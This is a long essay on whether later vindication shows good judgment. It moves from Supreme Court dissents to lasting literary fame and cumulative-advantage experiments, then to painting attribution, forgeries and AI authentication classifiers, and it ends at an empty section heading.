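In either example, the fact that a dissent was never adopted is very weak evidence that it was wrong. With the first set of numbers, it lowers the probability that the dissent was right only from 30 percent to 29 percent, because the Court adopts very few dissents, even good ones. So we shouldn't conclude that Harlan was wrong about grand juries just because no majority has agreed with him.

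The more often a judge dissents, the more likely the judge is to be vindicated by luck. If every dissent had a 2 percent chance of becoming law regardless of merit, a judge who wrote a hundred would have about an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one become law.

These numbers are invented, and we can't replace them with real ones, because we would first need to know which dissents were right. Some lawyers might say that the law is whatever the Court now holds. Adoption would then make a dissent correct, as the style guide did with the unhyphenated compound, so it wouldn't show foresight about the law. (The dissenter might still deserve credit for predicting what the Court would do.)

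### Telling persuasion from appointments

We can get indirect evidence about the ratio by finding out why a later majority agreed, for example by looking for judges who changed their own votes. *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority* (Baird and Jacobi, 2009) describes a dispute about a park in Macon, Georgia, that a senator had left to the city for white people only. In 1966 the Court ruled against a plan to keep the park segregated by handing it to private trustees. Hugo Black dissented with two others, arguing that the case was about a state's power over wills. The senator's heirs then sued to get the land back, and in 1970 Black wrote for a majority of five in their favor. The two extra votes came from a new chief justice and from Byron White, who had been on the other side in 1966.

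White's vote doesn't necessarily show that he was persuaded, because the Court had to decide a different question in the second case: who should own the land if the city could not run the park as the will required. Baird and Jacobi think dissenters often influence the law this way, by showing future litigants how to raise a different question that splits the old majority. They studied dissents from the 1953 to 1985 terms that raised the balance of state and federal power when the majority had not mentioned it. After such dissents, the Court decided more cases in the same area on that basis, and the former minority won significantly more often. This worked for both liberals and conservatives. The results are good evidence that dissenters can be skillful strategists, though they may still be wrong about the law.

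Adoption by judges of the opposite leaning is better evidence, because they have less reason to welcome the conclusion. Judges do sometimes vote against their own policy preferences. In a 2005 medical marijuana case, O'Connor voted to protect a California policy that she said she would have opposed as a voter, while John Paul Stevens voted against it although he liked it. *Brown* also had support from unlikely judges, since the justices who joined it included Black of Alabama, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan, and two others from states with segregated schools. *Slaughter* had no such support, since no Democratic appointee joined the majority. The vote therefore adds little evidence that the decision is right, though it doesn't show that the decision is wrong.

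We can also check some of the historical claims behind a dissent without counting judges. In *Slaughter*, both sides discussed a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that the president could remove department heads without the Senate's consent. Roberts thought this put the power beyond Congress's control. Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had never decided whether it could limit the reasons for removal. She quoted the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work Roberts also cited, as writing in 2006 that the debate did not settle this. Roberts answered that if removal is part of the president's constitutional power, Congress cannot restrict it. Historians can help establish what Congress decided in 1789, but they can't settle the legal argument that Roberts's answer depends on.

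### When later adoption can count

Anyone who wants to use later adoption to identify good judges should first decide what counts as adoption. A later court might cite a dissent favorably, use its reasoning, or reach the result it argued for. Courts have cited Scalia's *Morrison* dissent favorably and used some of its reasoning, but they have not adopted its result. The assessor should then calculate a judge's rate of success across all her dissents, including forgotten ones, and compare it with that of colleagues who dissented in similar cases.

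It also takes time to tell whether a dissent will become law. The precedents that the Court overturned in its 2005 to 2024 terms had stood for about 38 years on average, according to the Pew Research Center, so it is too early to judge most dissents from this century. Even a dissent that becomes law may later be overturned, as O'Connor's "undue burden" test was.

Finally, the later judges must have had a real chance to disagree. Comparing issues on which presidents screened their nominees with issues nobody asked about at appointment would help test this. If dissents on the unscreened issues still won over judges from both parties, appointments would be a less likely explanation for their success. The assessor should also check whether the later judges had new evidence, since a dissenter who guessed correctly in 1896 may have had no better reasons than the majority.

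## Whether lasting fame shows quality: canons and cumulative advantage

Presidents choose the judges who decide whether to adopt an earlier dissent, but nobody chooses Homer's readers. His poems have pleased people in many countries for more than 2,500 years, and critics have long treated such lasting approval as strong evidence that a work is good. If it is, we can also grade past critics by checking whether the books they praised have lasted.

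### The test of time

David Hume argued that lasting fame shows quality, alongside his account of true judges. He thought authority or prejudice could make a bad poet fashionable, but that the fashion would neither last nor spread widely. He also thought envy could hold back a good poet only while his rivals were alive.

Samuel Johnson, the critic and dictionary maker, gave a fuller version in the preface to his 1765 edition of Shakespeare. He thought we can judge a mathematical proof at once, but can call a poem excellent only after comparing it with many others, just as nobody can call a mountain high who has seen only one. These comparisons take generations. By 1765 Shakespeare's patrons and enemies were long dead and his topical jokes had gone stale, so Johnson concluded that people now read him only for pleasure. But he also complained that some people admire anything old and forget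 that chance sometimes helps a work survive.

In *The Test of Time* (1982), the philosopher Anthony Savile made the test stricter. A dull chronicle may survive because historians need it, so for Savile survival is not enough. People must also continue to find the work worth their attention, on a proper understanding of it and for reasons that bear on its merit as art. This excludes the chronicle, but a critic now has to decide which understanding is proper and which reasons count.

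All three versions hold only if influences other than merit fade. Leo Tolstoy thought that in Shakespeare's case they had grown. He found the plays tedious and badly made, and in a 1906 essay he attributed their fame to a kind of mass suggestion started by German critics in the eighteenth century. George Orwell replied in 1947 that nobody could refute Tolstoy by argument, and that the only test of literary merit is survival, "which is itself merely an index to majority opinion." But Tolstoy had offered an explanation for the majority's opinion, so citing that opinion doesn't answer him.

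### How survival can reproduce itself

In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith described how a poem comes to last. It first survives because it does something well for some group of people. They copy it, quote it and put it in anthologies, so the next generation is more likely to meet it. Teachers then use it to show students what a good poem is, and those students learn to judge other poems by its example and to excuse its faults. In time the poem helps to form the taste of the people who judge it.

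Smith objected to inferring from a work's survival that it has merit independent of its readers. She didn't think survival was arbitrary, since a useless poem would never have found readers in the first place. By the time Johnson noted that Shakespeare's patrons were dead, theaters, schools and publishers had taken over the job of supporting his work.

In this kind of process, which sociologists call *cumulative advantage*, early success causes later success regardless of quality. Suppose two equally good novels start with one reader each, and every new reader picks a novel with a probability equal to its share of the readers so far. Each novel's share soon settles down, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time, one novel ends up with more than three quarters of the readers. A historian who saw only the result might conclude that readers had carefully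 compared the two novels and judged that one better.

Now suppose one novel is better. New readers still choose between the two in proportion to their past recommendations, but half of those who open the better novel recommend it, compared with 40 percent for the other. The better novel will eventually overtake its rival, as Hume and Johnson expected. But if it has only 91 of the first 1,000 recommendations, it won't catch up until the two have about 18 million between them. The test of time can therefore be sound in principle but take longer than most books continue to find readers.

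### The Music Lab experiment

We would have to rerun history several times to find out how much of a work's fame was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close to this with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

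The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In every world, all songs started with zero downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared on a grid in random positions. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top.

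Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability by how much a song's share of downloads differed, on average, between two worlds. For comparison, they split the people who chose alone into two random groups. The approximate results below come from two later papers, Salganik and Watts's *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009) and Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues' *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012).

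| | Random grid | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, people choosing alone | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Difference in a song's share, people choosing alone | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Difference in a song's share, between worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The average song had about 2.1 percent of the downloads, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen. In a 2007 New York Times Magazine article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro. The song ranked 26th among people choosing alone, but first in one world and 40th in another.

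"Best" here means most downloaded by people in the independent condition. This measures what these visitors liked when nobody had influenced them, but it isn't ground truth about the songs. Salganik and Watts later preferred to call it "appeal", with good reason, because it varied with the audience. When they repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 other people, most of them older, the two groups' independent choices correlated at only 0.37. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, usually finished in the bottom half with the younger visitors but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. The visitors also had less practice than Hume wanted in a judge, since Salganik and colleagues report that the median visitor in the two original experiments listened to one song.

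Social influence seems to have mainly affected which songs people tried. Visitors who saw the ranked list had almost a 50 percent chance of listening to the most popular song and about a 5 percent chance of listening to one in the middle. Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts had no effect on whether people downloaded a song after hearing it. Part of their evidence is weak because it comes from people who had never seen the counts. Among these people, songs with attractive titles were no more likely to please those who listened. Their better evidence is a simulation in which popularity affects only listening, and which reproduces the experiment's results quite closely. If canons work like this, readers of Shakespeare may be judging him honestly, but they haven't tried most of his competitors.

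### Turning the charts upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They had 12,207 people use the Music Lab site, and in two of the worlds they inverted the download counts after a start-up period. The most popular song now appeared at the bottom of the list with the fewest downloads, the second most popular appeared just above it with the second fewest, and so on.

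For most songs, false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list led them to music they didn't like. An outsider could therefore measure the harm from this kind of false ranking, without knowing which songs are good, by counting the visitors who download nothing.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt was interested in how the best songs recovered. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he points out that a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its current share of choices. Suppose 95 percent of earlier people chose it, but only 15 percent would choose it if left alone. If the next person gives equal weight to the earlier choices and her own preference, she has a 55 percent chance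 of choosing it. Its share then falls, which weakens its influence on the person after her, and so on until the better option leads.

When van de Rijt reanalyzed the original Music Lab data, he found this correction happening. He compared each world's ranking of the songs with the ranking by people who chose alone. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the match was closer in the second half of the downloads than in the first. When the songs appeared in a random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and the maximum for samples of that size was about 0.79 even without social influence. When they appeared in a ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, with a maximum of about 0.75, so the correction was incomplete. Van de Rijt's claim is about the order of the songs, and he accepts that influence still exaggerated the winners' leads.

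Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between pairs of wallpapers, artworks, song fragments and other things. In each pair, he gave a fake lead of about 93 percent to 7 to the less popular option, which 31 to 41 percent of people had picked when choosing alone. In all seven pairs, the option that most people preferred on their own regained the majority.

This supports Hume and Johnson, but another version of the experiment, reported in the same article's appendix, gives some support to Smith. In that version, people could choose only among options that two earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the program recorded that choice automatically. The less popular option now kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. A school syllabus resembles this version more than the first, because students can't prefer a poem that nobody has shown them.

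There is also some evidence that unfair praise lasts longer than unfair criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a website, in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave some comments a fake vote. Comments with a fake positive vote attracted more positive votes. Comments with a fake negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds and ended up no worse off than comments without a fake vote.

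### Prizes, galleries and careers

Early prizes and lasting fame could each be used to check the other. At the Athenian drama festival of 431 BC, the judges ranked Euripides last for a set of plays that included *Medea*. In 1942 *Citizen Kane* lost the Academy Award for best picture to *How Green Was My Valley*, and then came first in five successive once-a-decade polls of film critics. People remember such cases because they are surprising, so they are weak evidence that juries have poor foresight. They also provide no evidence about the opposite mistake, in which a mediocre winner becomes famous because it won.

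The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels lets researchers separate the effect of a prize on a pianist's career from the effect of talent. Its piano finalists play on successive evenings, in an order decided by lot, and those who play early in the week tend to get lower places. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) found strong evidence of bias in the piano and violin rankings between 1956 and 1999. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used the draw from eleven competitions to separate the two effects. The draw doesn't depend on talent, so if the pianists who drew the favorable evenings also had better careers, their higher places must have helped them.

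High rankings from the jury did help careers, according to *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), an earlier version of the study. The method assumes that the draw affects careers only through the jury's ranking. This could be wrong if, for example, more concert agents attend the final evening. But the result means we can't use the winners' later fame to show that the jury chose well, because the jury's choice helped make them famous.

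In 370 editions of international music competitions, Asmat, Borowiecki and Law found that juries and audiences agreed on the winner almost 40 percent of the time, and only 27 percent in piano competitions. Winning the audience prize predicted winning later competitions, while winning the jury's first prize did not. This casts some doubt on the juries' judgment, but later competitions have juries too, and the audience prize may simply reflect a pianist's ability to charm a hall, which would also help in later competitions.

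In the visual arts, early success depends largely on which galleries and museums exhibit an artist. Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018) used exhibition records to follow artists' careers in *Quantifying reputation and success in art*. The data covered 496,354 artists in 143 countries from 1980 to 2016, according to Northeastern University's *Why there are no more Van Goghs*. The researchers measured an institution's prestige by its centrality in the network of institutions, and an artist's initial reputation by the prestige of the institutions that held her first five exhibitions.

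Fraiberger and colleagues found that 58.6 percent of the 4,058 artists who started with a high reputation stayed at prestigious venues for the rest of their recorded careers. Only 0.2 percent had fallen to the bottom 40 percent by their latest five exhibitions. Among those who started with a low reputation, 10.2 percent reached the top 20 percent, and many others dropped out.

Cumulative advantage could produce these numbers, but the best galleries could produce much the same ones by being excellent at spotting talent. ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) objected that the early success of successful artists doesn't tell us why they had it, and that a larger data set won't help. We have no equivalent of the pianists' lottery here. If a prestigious gallery had too many good applicants and drew lots among the last few, we could compare the careers of those it took with the careers of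 those it turned away.

### Does seeing a painting make people like it?

The psychologist James Cutting suspected that people like famous paintings partly because they have seen them before, even if they don't remember it. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*. In a 2003 article on French Impressionism, Cutting reported that Cornell students tended to prefer the paintings that appeared more often in the university library's books. Those paintings might also have been better, so in one of his courses he briefly showed the rarer paintings more often than the common ones, without comment, over the term. The students in that course did not prefer the commonly reproduced paintings.

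Cutting thought that exposure helps maintain the canon. The painter Gustave Caillebotte left his collection of Impressionist works to the French state when he died in 1894. The state hung part of it in a Paris museum, and Cutting argued that this display influenced which paintings appeared in books for the next century.

Aaron Meskin and colleagues replied with an experiment in "Mere Exposure to Bad Art" (2013). They showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom most critics despise, and landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it, but their liking for the Millais landscapes showed no such decline.

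Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides merit, so a stronger test would use a dozen painters of each kind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure can make people like anything. The paintings Cutting used were all by capable artists. Perhaps exposure can decide which of two good Impressionists becomes famous but can't keep a bad one's work on display, much as the worst songs in Music Lab never became great hits.

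### What became of rejected manuscripts

Editors have to guess at a work's quality before it has any readers. Salganik and Watts recall that eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, and that MCA Records spent $2.2 million on Carly Hennessy, a singer whose first album sold 378 copies in its first three months. To judge gatekeepers fairly, we need to track every work they considered.

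In a 2015 paper, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, Annals of Internal Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet. Of these, 808 were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

The rejection of all 14 is weaker evidence against the editors than it sounds, because the journals accepted only about 6 percent of submissions, and a lottery at that rate would have had about a 40 percent chance of missing all 14. The rest of the results favor the editors. Papers they rejected at once later received fewer citations than papers they rejected after review, and papers with better reviews received more. So the editors could tell ordinary work from weak work but showed no sign of recognizing the most influential papers.

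Citations are a proxy for quality here, and the journal affects how many a paper receives. A paper in The Lancet gets more attention than it would elsewhere, so the 14 papers are more impressive for having succeeded without that help. But some authors presumably improved their rejected papers before submitting them again, so the editors may have turned down worse versions than the ones later cited.

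### When survival is informative

Survival is stronger evidence of quality if people have discovered a work several times without relying on one another. The *Epic of Gilgamesh* was lost for about two thousand years until archaeologists dug up its tablets at Nineveh in the 1850s. No chain of teachers had kept its reputation alive, so the modern readers who came to admire it didn't get their opinion from the Babylonian scribes who had admired it before them. The case is imperfect, because the epic first caused a sensation for its flood story, which resembles Noah's, and modern readers could only find it because the scribes had copied it so often.

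Rival institutions can have some of the same effect. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which van de Rijt also reanalyzed, people gave an obviously wrong answer 37 percent of the time after everybody else in the room had given it. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9 percent. A field with a single academy has no such dissenter, and a second academy helps only if the two choose independently. Soviet and American theaters both staged a great deal of Shakespeare, but their choices weren't independent because both had inherited him from nineteenth-century Europe.

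We also need to know what was lost. Euripides wrote about ninety plays, and nineteen survive under his name. Ten come from a selection that ancient readers seem to have made. The other nine come from part of an alphabetical collection of his works that survived by luck. If the chosen ten are clearly better than the other nine, the selectors had some judgment. Most critics would put *Medea* and *Hippolytus* above most of the nine, though critics have also had longer to get used to those two. But centuries of teaching did not fix the plays' rank permanently. Byzantine schools taught *Hecuba*, *Orestes* and *The Phoenician Women* above all the rest, and few critics today would pick those three as his best.

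Recent works leave better records. A 2026 editorial, *‘Evergreen’ songs as an experimental model for studying cultural evolution*, proposes comparing songs that last with songs that were equally successful at first but then disappeared, adjusting for marketing, early chart positions and later exposure. If the lasting songs shared some feature that listeners could recognize in advance, luck would be a less likely explanation for their survival. Nobody has yet reported results from such a comparison.

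The fairest way to grade critics by what lasts is to use praise or blame that nobody heard, because it can't have affected which works lasted. Samuel Pepys wrote his diary in shorthand, and it stayed unpublished until 1825. In 1662 he called *A Midsummer Night's Dream* the most insipid play he had ever seen, and a few years later he thought *Othello* was poor compared with *The Adventures of Five Hours*, a comedy that hardly anyone now reads.

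## Attributing paintings: the trained eye and the laboratory

People can sometimes find out who painted an unsigned portrait, whereas nobody can check Samuel Pepys's opinions of plays against a fact. A forger may confess, or a chemist may find a pigment that no shop sold in the supposed painter's lifetime. Such evidence can settle a dispute over the experts' judgment, as emptying the cask did for Sancho's kinsmen and the people who laughed at them. Attribution is therefore a good case for comparing trained judgment with answers found later.

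### Ears, hands and first impressions

Art historians use the word *connoisseurship* for attributing and valuing works of art by trained looking. Giovanni Morelli, an Italian who had studied medicine, wanted to make it more scientific. In the 1870s and 1880s he developed a method based on small and unimportant details, as Spector recounts in *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis*. Morelli reasoned that a copyist takes trouble over faces and composition but paints an earlobe or a fingernail from habit. His method works roughly like this:

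1. Collect paintings that are securely by the artist.
2. Note how he usually forms ears, hands, fingernails and folds of cloth.
3. Look for the same forms in the disputed painting.

Morelli's most famous success was attributing a sleeping Venus in Dresden to Giorgione in 1880. The gallery had listed it as a copy after Titian. A Venetian nobleman had recorded seeing a sleeping Venus with a Cupid by Giorgione in 1525, and X-rays of the Dresden picture later revealed a Cupid under a restorer's paint. This is good support for the attribution, but Morelli could have read the nobleman's notes, which had been in print since 1800. The nobleman also wrote that Titian finished the picture, and scholars still disagree about how much of it is Titian's.

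The method's weak point is step 1. Salt points out in *Snow White meets Giovanni Morelli* that it takes a fairly large number of known works to establish how an artist habitually painted ears. Giorgione left only a handful. If a pupil painted one of the "secure" works, the pupil's way of painting ears becomes part of the standard.

Bernard Berenson began as Morelli's follower but relied increasingly on his overall sense of a picture's quality. Max Friedländer, the German authority on early Netherlandish painting, went further and compared recognizing a painter to recognizing a friend, which we do immediately without being able to list the friend's features. That seems a fair description of what long practice can do, but it gives an outsider little to check, whereas a critic who doubts one of Morelli's attributions can look at the painted ear.

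Berenson revised his opinions, sometimes at his own expense. According to Coviello, he attributed a Virgin and Child in his own collection to Lorenzo Lotto in 1912, but by 1955 he considered it only close to Lotto. His larger financial interests, however, favored generous attributions. For years the dealer Joseph Duveen secretly paid him a share of the profits on Italian paintings, so he gained when a picture he had vouched for sold at a high price.

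### What a laboratory can establish

Laboratory tests don't depend on anybody's eye for style, but most of them only date a painting's materials:

- *Pigments.* Prussian blue dates from the early 1700s, and titanium white wasn't in general use by artists until about 1920. If either is in the original paint, the picture can't be older than the pigment. Finding only old pigments proves much less, because a forger can still buy them. The chemist must also make sure that a modern pigment didn't come from a restorer.
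- *Tree rings.* In *dendrochronology*, analysts measure the rings in a wooden panel and match the pattern of wide and narrow rings with dated timber from the same region. The tree was still alive when it formed the last ring, so the painter can't have used the panel before then. He could have used it much later.
- *X-radiography.* Lead white blocks X-rays, so an X-ray image can reveal an earlier picture underneath, or changes the painter made as he worked. It also shows how cracks run through the layers.

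A fourth test uses radioactivity in lead white, the main white pigment of the old masters. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967), in *Dating and Authenticating Works of Art by Measurement of Natural Alpha Emitters*, described how it distinguishes old lead from modern lead. Lead ore contains radium-226, which slowly turns into lead-210. When people smelt the ore, most of the radium goes into the waste, while the lead-210 stays with the metal. With little radium left to replace it, the extra lead-210 halves every 22 years:

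lead-210 now = R + (L − R) · (1/2)^(t/22)

Here R is the radioactivity from the remaining radium, L is the radioactivity from lead-210 just after smelting, and t is the number of years since. After 150 years less than 1 percent of the extra lead-210 is left, so the two measurements should be almost equal in a seventeenth-century painting. A supposed Frans Hals on the cover of a United States Atomic Energy Commission booklet failed this test, which showed that the painting's lead was no more than 50 years old.

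The test can't distinguish a painting of 1660 from one of 1800, and a forger could pass it by making his white paint from old roofing lead. These methods can rule out an attribution but can't confirm one, because a picture that passes all four tests may still be by a neighbor who bought panels and paints from the same shops as the artist.

### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

In 1937 the Dutch scholar Abraham Bredius, then in his eighties, examined *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which had supposedly come from a private family. He declared in *The Burlington Magazine* that it was by Johannes Vermeer, and perhaps his greatest work. Some scholars, including Bredius, believed that Vermeer had painted religious pictures under Italian influence, and this picture fit that theory. An agent for Duveen saw it that autumn and cabled home that it was a "rotten fake". The Boijmans Museum in Rotterdam still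 acquired it for more than half a million guilders.

The painter was Han van Meegeren, whose own work had disappointed the critics. He had scraped down an old canvas, mixed his paints with a synthetic resin that hardened in an oven, and rolled the canvas to crack the surface. The website Essential Vermeer recounts that the success of *Emmaus* encouraged him to paint more fakes, including a *Last Supper*. The later ones were cruder, but they resembled *Emmaus*, which experts had accepted as a Vermeer and now used as one of their standards for judging the others.

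One of van Meegeren's fake Vermeers went to Hermann Göring. Dutch police traced the sale to van Meegeren and arrested him in 1945 for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed that he had painted it, along with *Emmaus* and several others. His confession alone was weak evidence, since forgery carried a much lighter penalty than collaboration. To prove his skill, he painted another "Vermeer", *Jesus Among the Doctors*, under police guard.

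A committee led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans found better evidence in the pictures themselves. As RKD's *Counting Vermeer* explains, the surface cracks of a genuine old master match those in its X-ray image, but the confiscated paintings had many more cracks on the surface than the X-rays showed. The committee also found the synthetic resin. In 1947 a court sentenced van Meegeren to a year in prison, but he died before serving it.

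Some people still refused to believe him. The Belgian expert Jean Decoen argued in a 1951 book that *Emmaus* and one version of the *Last Supper* were real Vermeers. Keisch published lead-210 results for *Emmaus* in 1968. He measured 8.5 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead from lead-210 (using polonium-210, which it produces) and 0.8 from radium. If the lead was 300 years old, the formula gives a starting value of about 98,000, far more than ordinary lead ore could supply. If it was 30 years old, the starting value was about 21, which is unremarkable.

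So we know Bredius was wrong without relying on another connoisseur. Duveen's agent had also relied on his eyes, so Bredius's mistake doesn't show that looking is useless. Friedländer remarked that forgeries have to be served hot, since a forger unknowingly paints to the taste of his own time. People in 1937 shared that taste and couldn't easily notice it. Many later viewers have thought the faces in *Emmaus* look like those of 1930s film stars.

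### Beltracchi and the wrong white

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi looked for titles of lost works in old catalogues and painted pictures to match them; he seldom copied existing ones. His wife Helene posed as her own grandmother for a photograph made to look old, with some of the fakes on the wall. Werner Spies, a leading authority on Max Ernst, authenticated seven of Beltracchi's fake Ernsts.

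In 2006 a Cologne auction house sold one of Beltracchi's fakes, supposedly painted by Heinrich Campendonk in 1914, for nearly 3 million euros. The buyer had it tested, and the laboratory found titanium white, a pigment not yet sold in 1914. Beltracchi had used a tube of zinc white whose label didn't mention titanium. In 2011 a court sentenced him to six years in prison for fourteen forgeries, a small part of the number he says he painted.

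His mistake with the tube exposed him, so his case tells us little about more careful forgers. Tests of detection software have the same problem. *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) mentions that the Swiss company Art Recognition analyzed brushstrokes with a model of Max Pechstein's style and detected a Beltracchi fake. This is impressive if the model also accepts genuine Pechsteins and its developers didn't train it on Beltracchi's work. Even then, a known fake is an easier test than an undetected one.

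### Rembrandts that come and go

Bredius also published a catalogue of 611 Rembrandt paintings in 1935, but Horst Gerson's 1968 catalogue listed about 420. In 1968 a group of Dutch scholars also founded the Rembrandt Research Project to determine which paintings were his. They expected scientific tests to expose many later imitations, but tree-ring dating showed that nearly all the oak panels were from the right period. Most of the doubtful pictures were probably by Rembrandt's pupils, who used the same materials in his workshop.

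The project therefore had to rely on connoisseurship. It classified paintings as by Rembrandt, not by Rembrandt, or undecided. Schwartz (2024) recalls news stories of the time, including a 1989 report that the group had rejected 39 more pictures, one of them in the Metropolitan Museum. But in the project's final volume, published in 2014, Ernst van de Wetering reattributed 70 paintings to Rembrandt. According to Artnet News, the project itself had earlier rejected 44 of them. He thought his former colleagues had tended to reject paintings.

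For each of those 44 paintings, one of the project's two verdicts must be wrong, at least if a single person painted it. The wrong one could be the second. Van de Wetering had studied Rembrandt for over forty years and had new technical evidence, but he was the last remaining member of the team, so nobody could outvote him. The project's later volumes are more willing to admit uncertainty, according to the National Gallery of Art in Washington, and Krzyżagorska-Pisarek writes that the project stopped claiming it could establish a definitive list.

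*Vision of Zacharias in the Temple*, dated 1633, is a recent example. Scholars rejected its attribution to Rembrandt in 1960, and a private collector bought it the next year. Smithsonian magazine's *They Joked About Discovering a Forgotten Masterpiece* reports that Gerson and the Rembrandt Research Project later confirmed the rejection without having seen the painting itself. According to CODART (2015), Friedländer, who spent months of each year traveling to see pictures, had warned that photographs should never be the basis of a judgment.

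In 2026, after a two-year study, the Rijksmuseum announced that Rembrandt had painted the work. Rijksmuseum's *A new Rembrandt discovered* lists the evidence. The pigments match his other work of the period, the tree rings fit the date, and the painter signed it while the paint was wet. He also first made the censer on the altar larger, which a copyist would have had no reason to do. This is good evidence against a later copy, but a pupil inventing his own composition could also have changed his mind about a censer. The museum's curator, Jonathan Bikker, admitted that the materials don't show who painted it. To decide that, he compared the brushwork and layers with those of undisputed Rembrandts, a better-equipped version of Morelli's method.

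### Software trained on accepted works

Several companies and universities now use AI for these comparisons. In *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, Holland (2026) describes how Art Recognition builds a classifier for each artist. Its staff collect photographs of widely accepted works, and a contrast set of copies, forgeries and pictures by similar painters. They cut the photographs into patches to preserve detail, and the model learns to tell the two groups apart. Shrinking the whole image instead would save computing power, but it would destroy the fine features that distinguish a forgery, as Frank and Frank (2020) explain in *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

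Developers then test the model on patches it hasn't seen. *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (2023) keeps all the patches from one painting in the same group, so the model can't succeed by recognizing another part of a picture it trained on. That study used 126 Van Goghs and only 19 known forgeries of his work. For some artists, even genuine works are scarce. *A Neural Network Looks at Leonardo's(?) Salvator Mundi* (2020) had twelve Leonardo images for training, and replacing one with another made the model perform worse.

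The labels come from art historians, so the model learns their mistakes too. *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers* (2023) took its genuine Van Goghs from the standard catalogue by J.-B. de la Faille, and took care to leave out those that experts now question. But the catalogue's first edition, in 1928, included about thirty paintings from the Berlin dealer Otto Wacker that de la Faille soon rejected as fakes. A classifier trained on that edition would have learned to classify Wacker's pictures as Van Goghs. High accuracy on held-out paintings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would only have measured agreement with de la Faille.

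Agreement between a model and a scholar can mislead for the same reason. Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán* describes a picture that the art historian Nils Büttner rejected. The company's model also rejected it, with a probability of 79 percent, and the company says it did so independently. But Büttner had helped validate the paintings used to train the model. Its result therefore gives his judgment some support, but less than a model trained on someone else's selection would.

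Some researchers have trained a model on paintings whose painters they know for certain. According to Smithsonian magazine, the model learned from 25 paintings by nine art students and then examined two works by El Greco. It analyzed the texture of the paint surface and attributed to El Greco parts of *The Baptism of Christ* that scholars had given to others. Training on the students' work avoids the inherited labels, but we don't know how well a method that separates living students will separate a master from his assistants after 400 years of aging and restoration.

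A percentage from a classifier also has to be read against how rare genuine paintings are among those it tests. Bikker gets about two emails a week from people who think they own a Rembrandt, and says that 99 percent of the time they don't. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 percent of genuine Rembrandts and 90 percent of other paintings. If we ran it on 10,000 pictures like the ones Bikker is emailed about, it would accept 90 of the 100 genuine ones and 990 of the 9,900 others. Only about 8 percent of the pictures it accepted would be Rembrandts.

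### Two answers about one Madonna

In 2023 two systems gave conflicting results on the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Virgin and Child. Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford used facial recognition to compare its faces with those in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. He concluded from this comparison and his colleagues' earlier research that the two paintings were "undoubtedly by the same artist". Art Recognition then gave an 85 percent probability that the Tondo was not by Raphael.

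The systems measured different things. Art Recognition's *Raphael* explains that the Bradford system looks for resemblance between faces. The company's chief executive, Carina Popovici, told The Art Newspaper (2023) that Art Recognition's model considers many other elements. This matters because a faithful copy of Raphael's Madonna would have her face. One Raphael specialist told the newspaper that the Tondo was clearly a nineteenth-century copy, so the match was no surprise. This is a strong objection to relying on faces, but it doesn't show that Art Recognition's model is accurate, and no independent check has settled who painted the Tondo. The company later published its Raphael dataset, so others can at least examine what the model was trained on.

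### The claimed Van Gogh and the two Van Eycks

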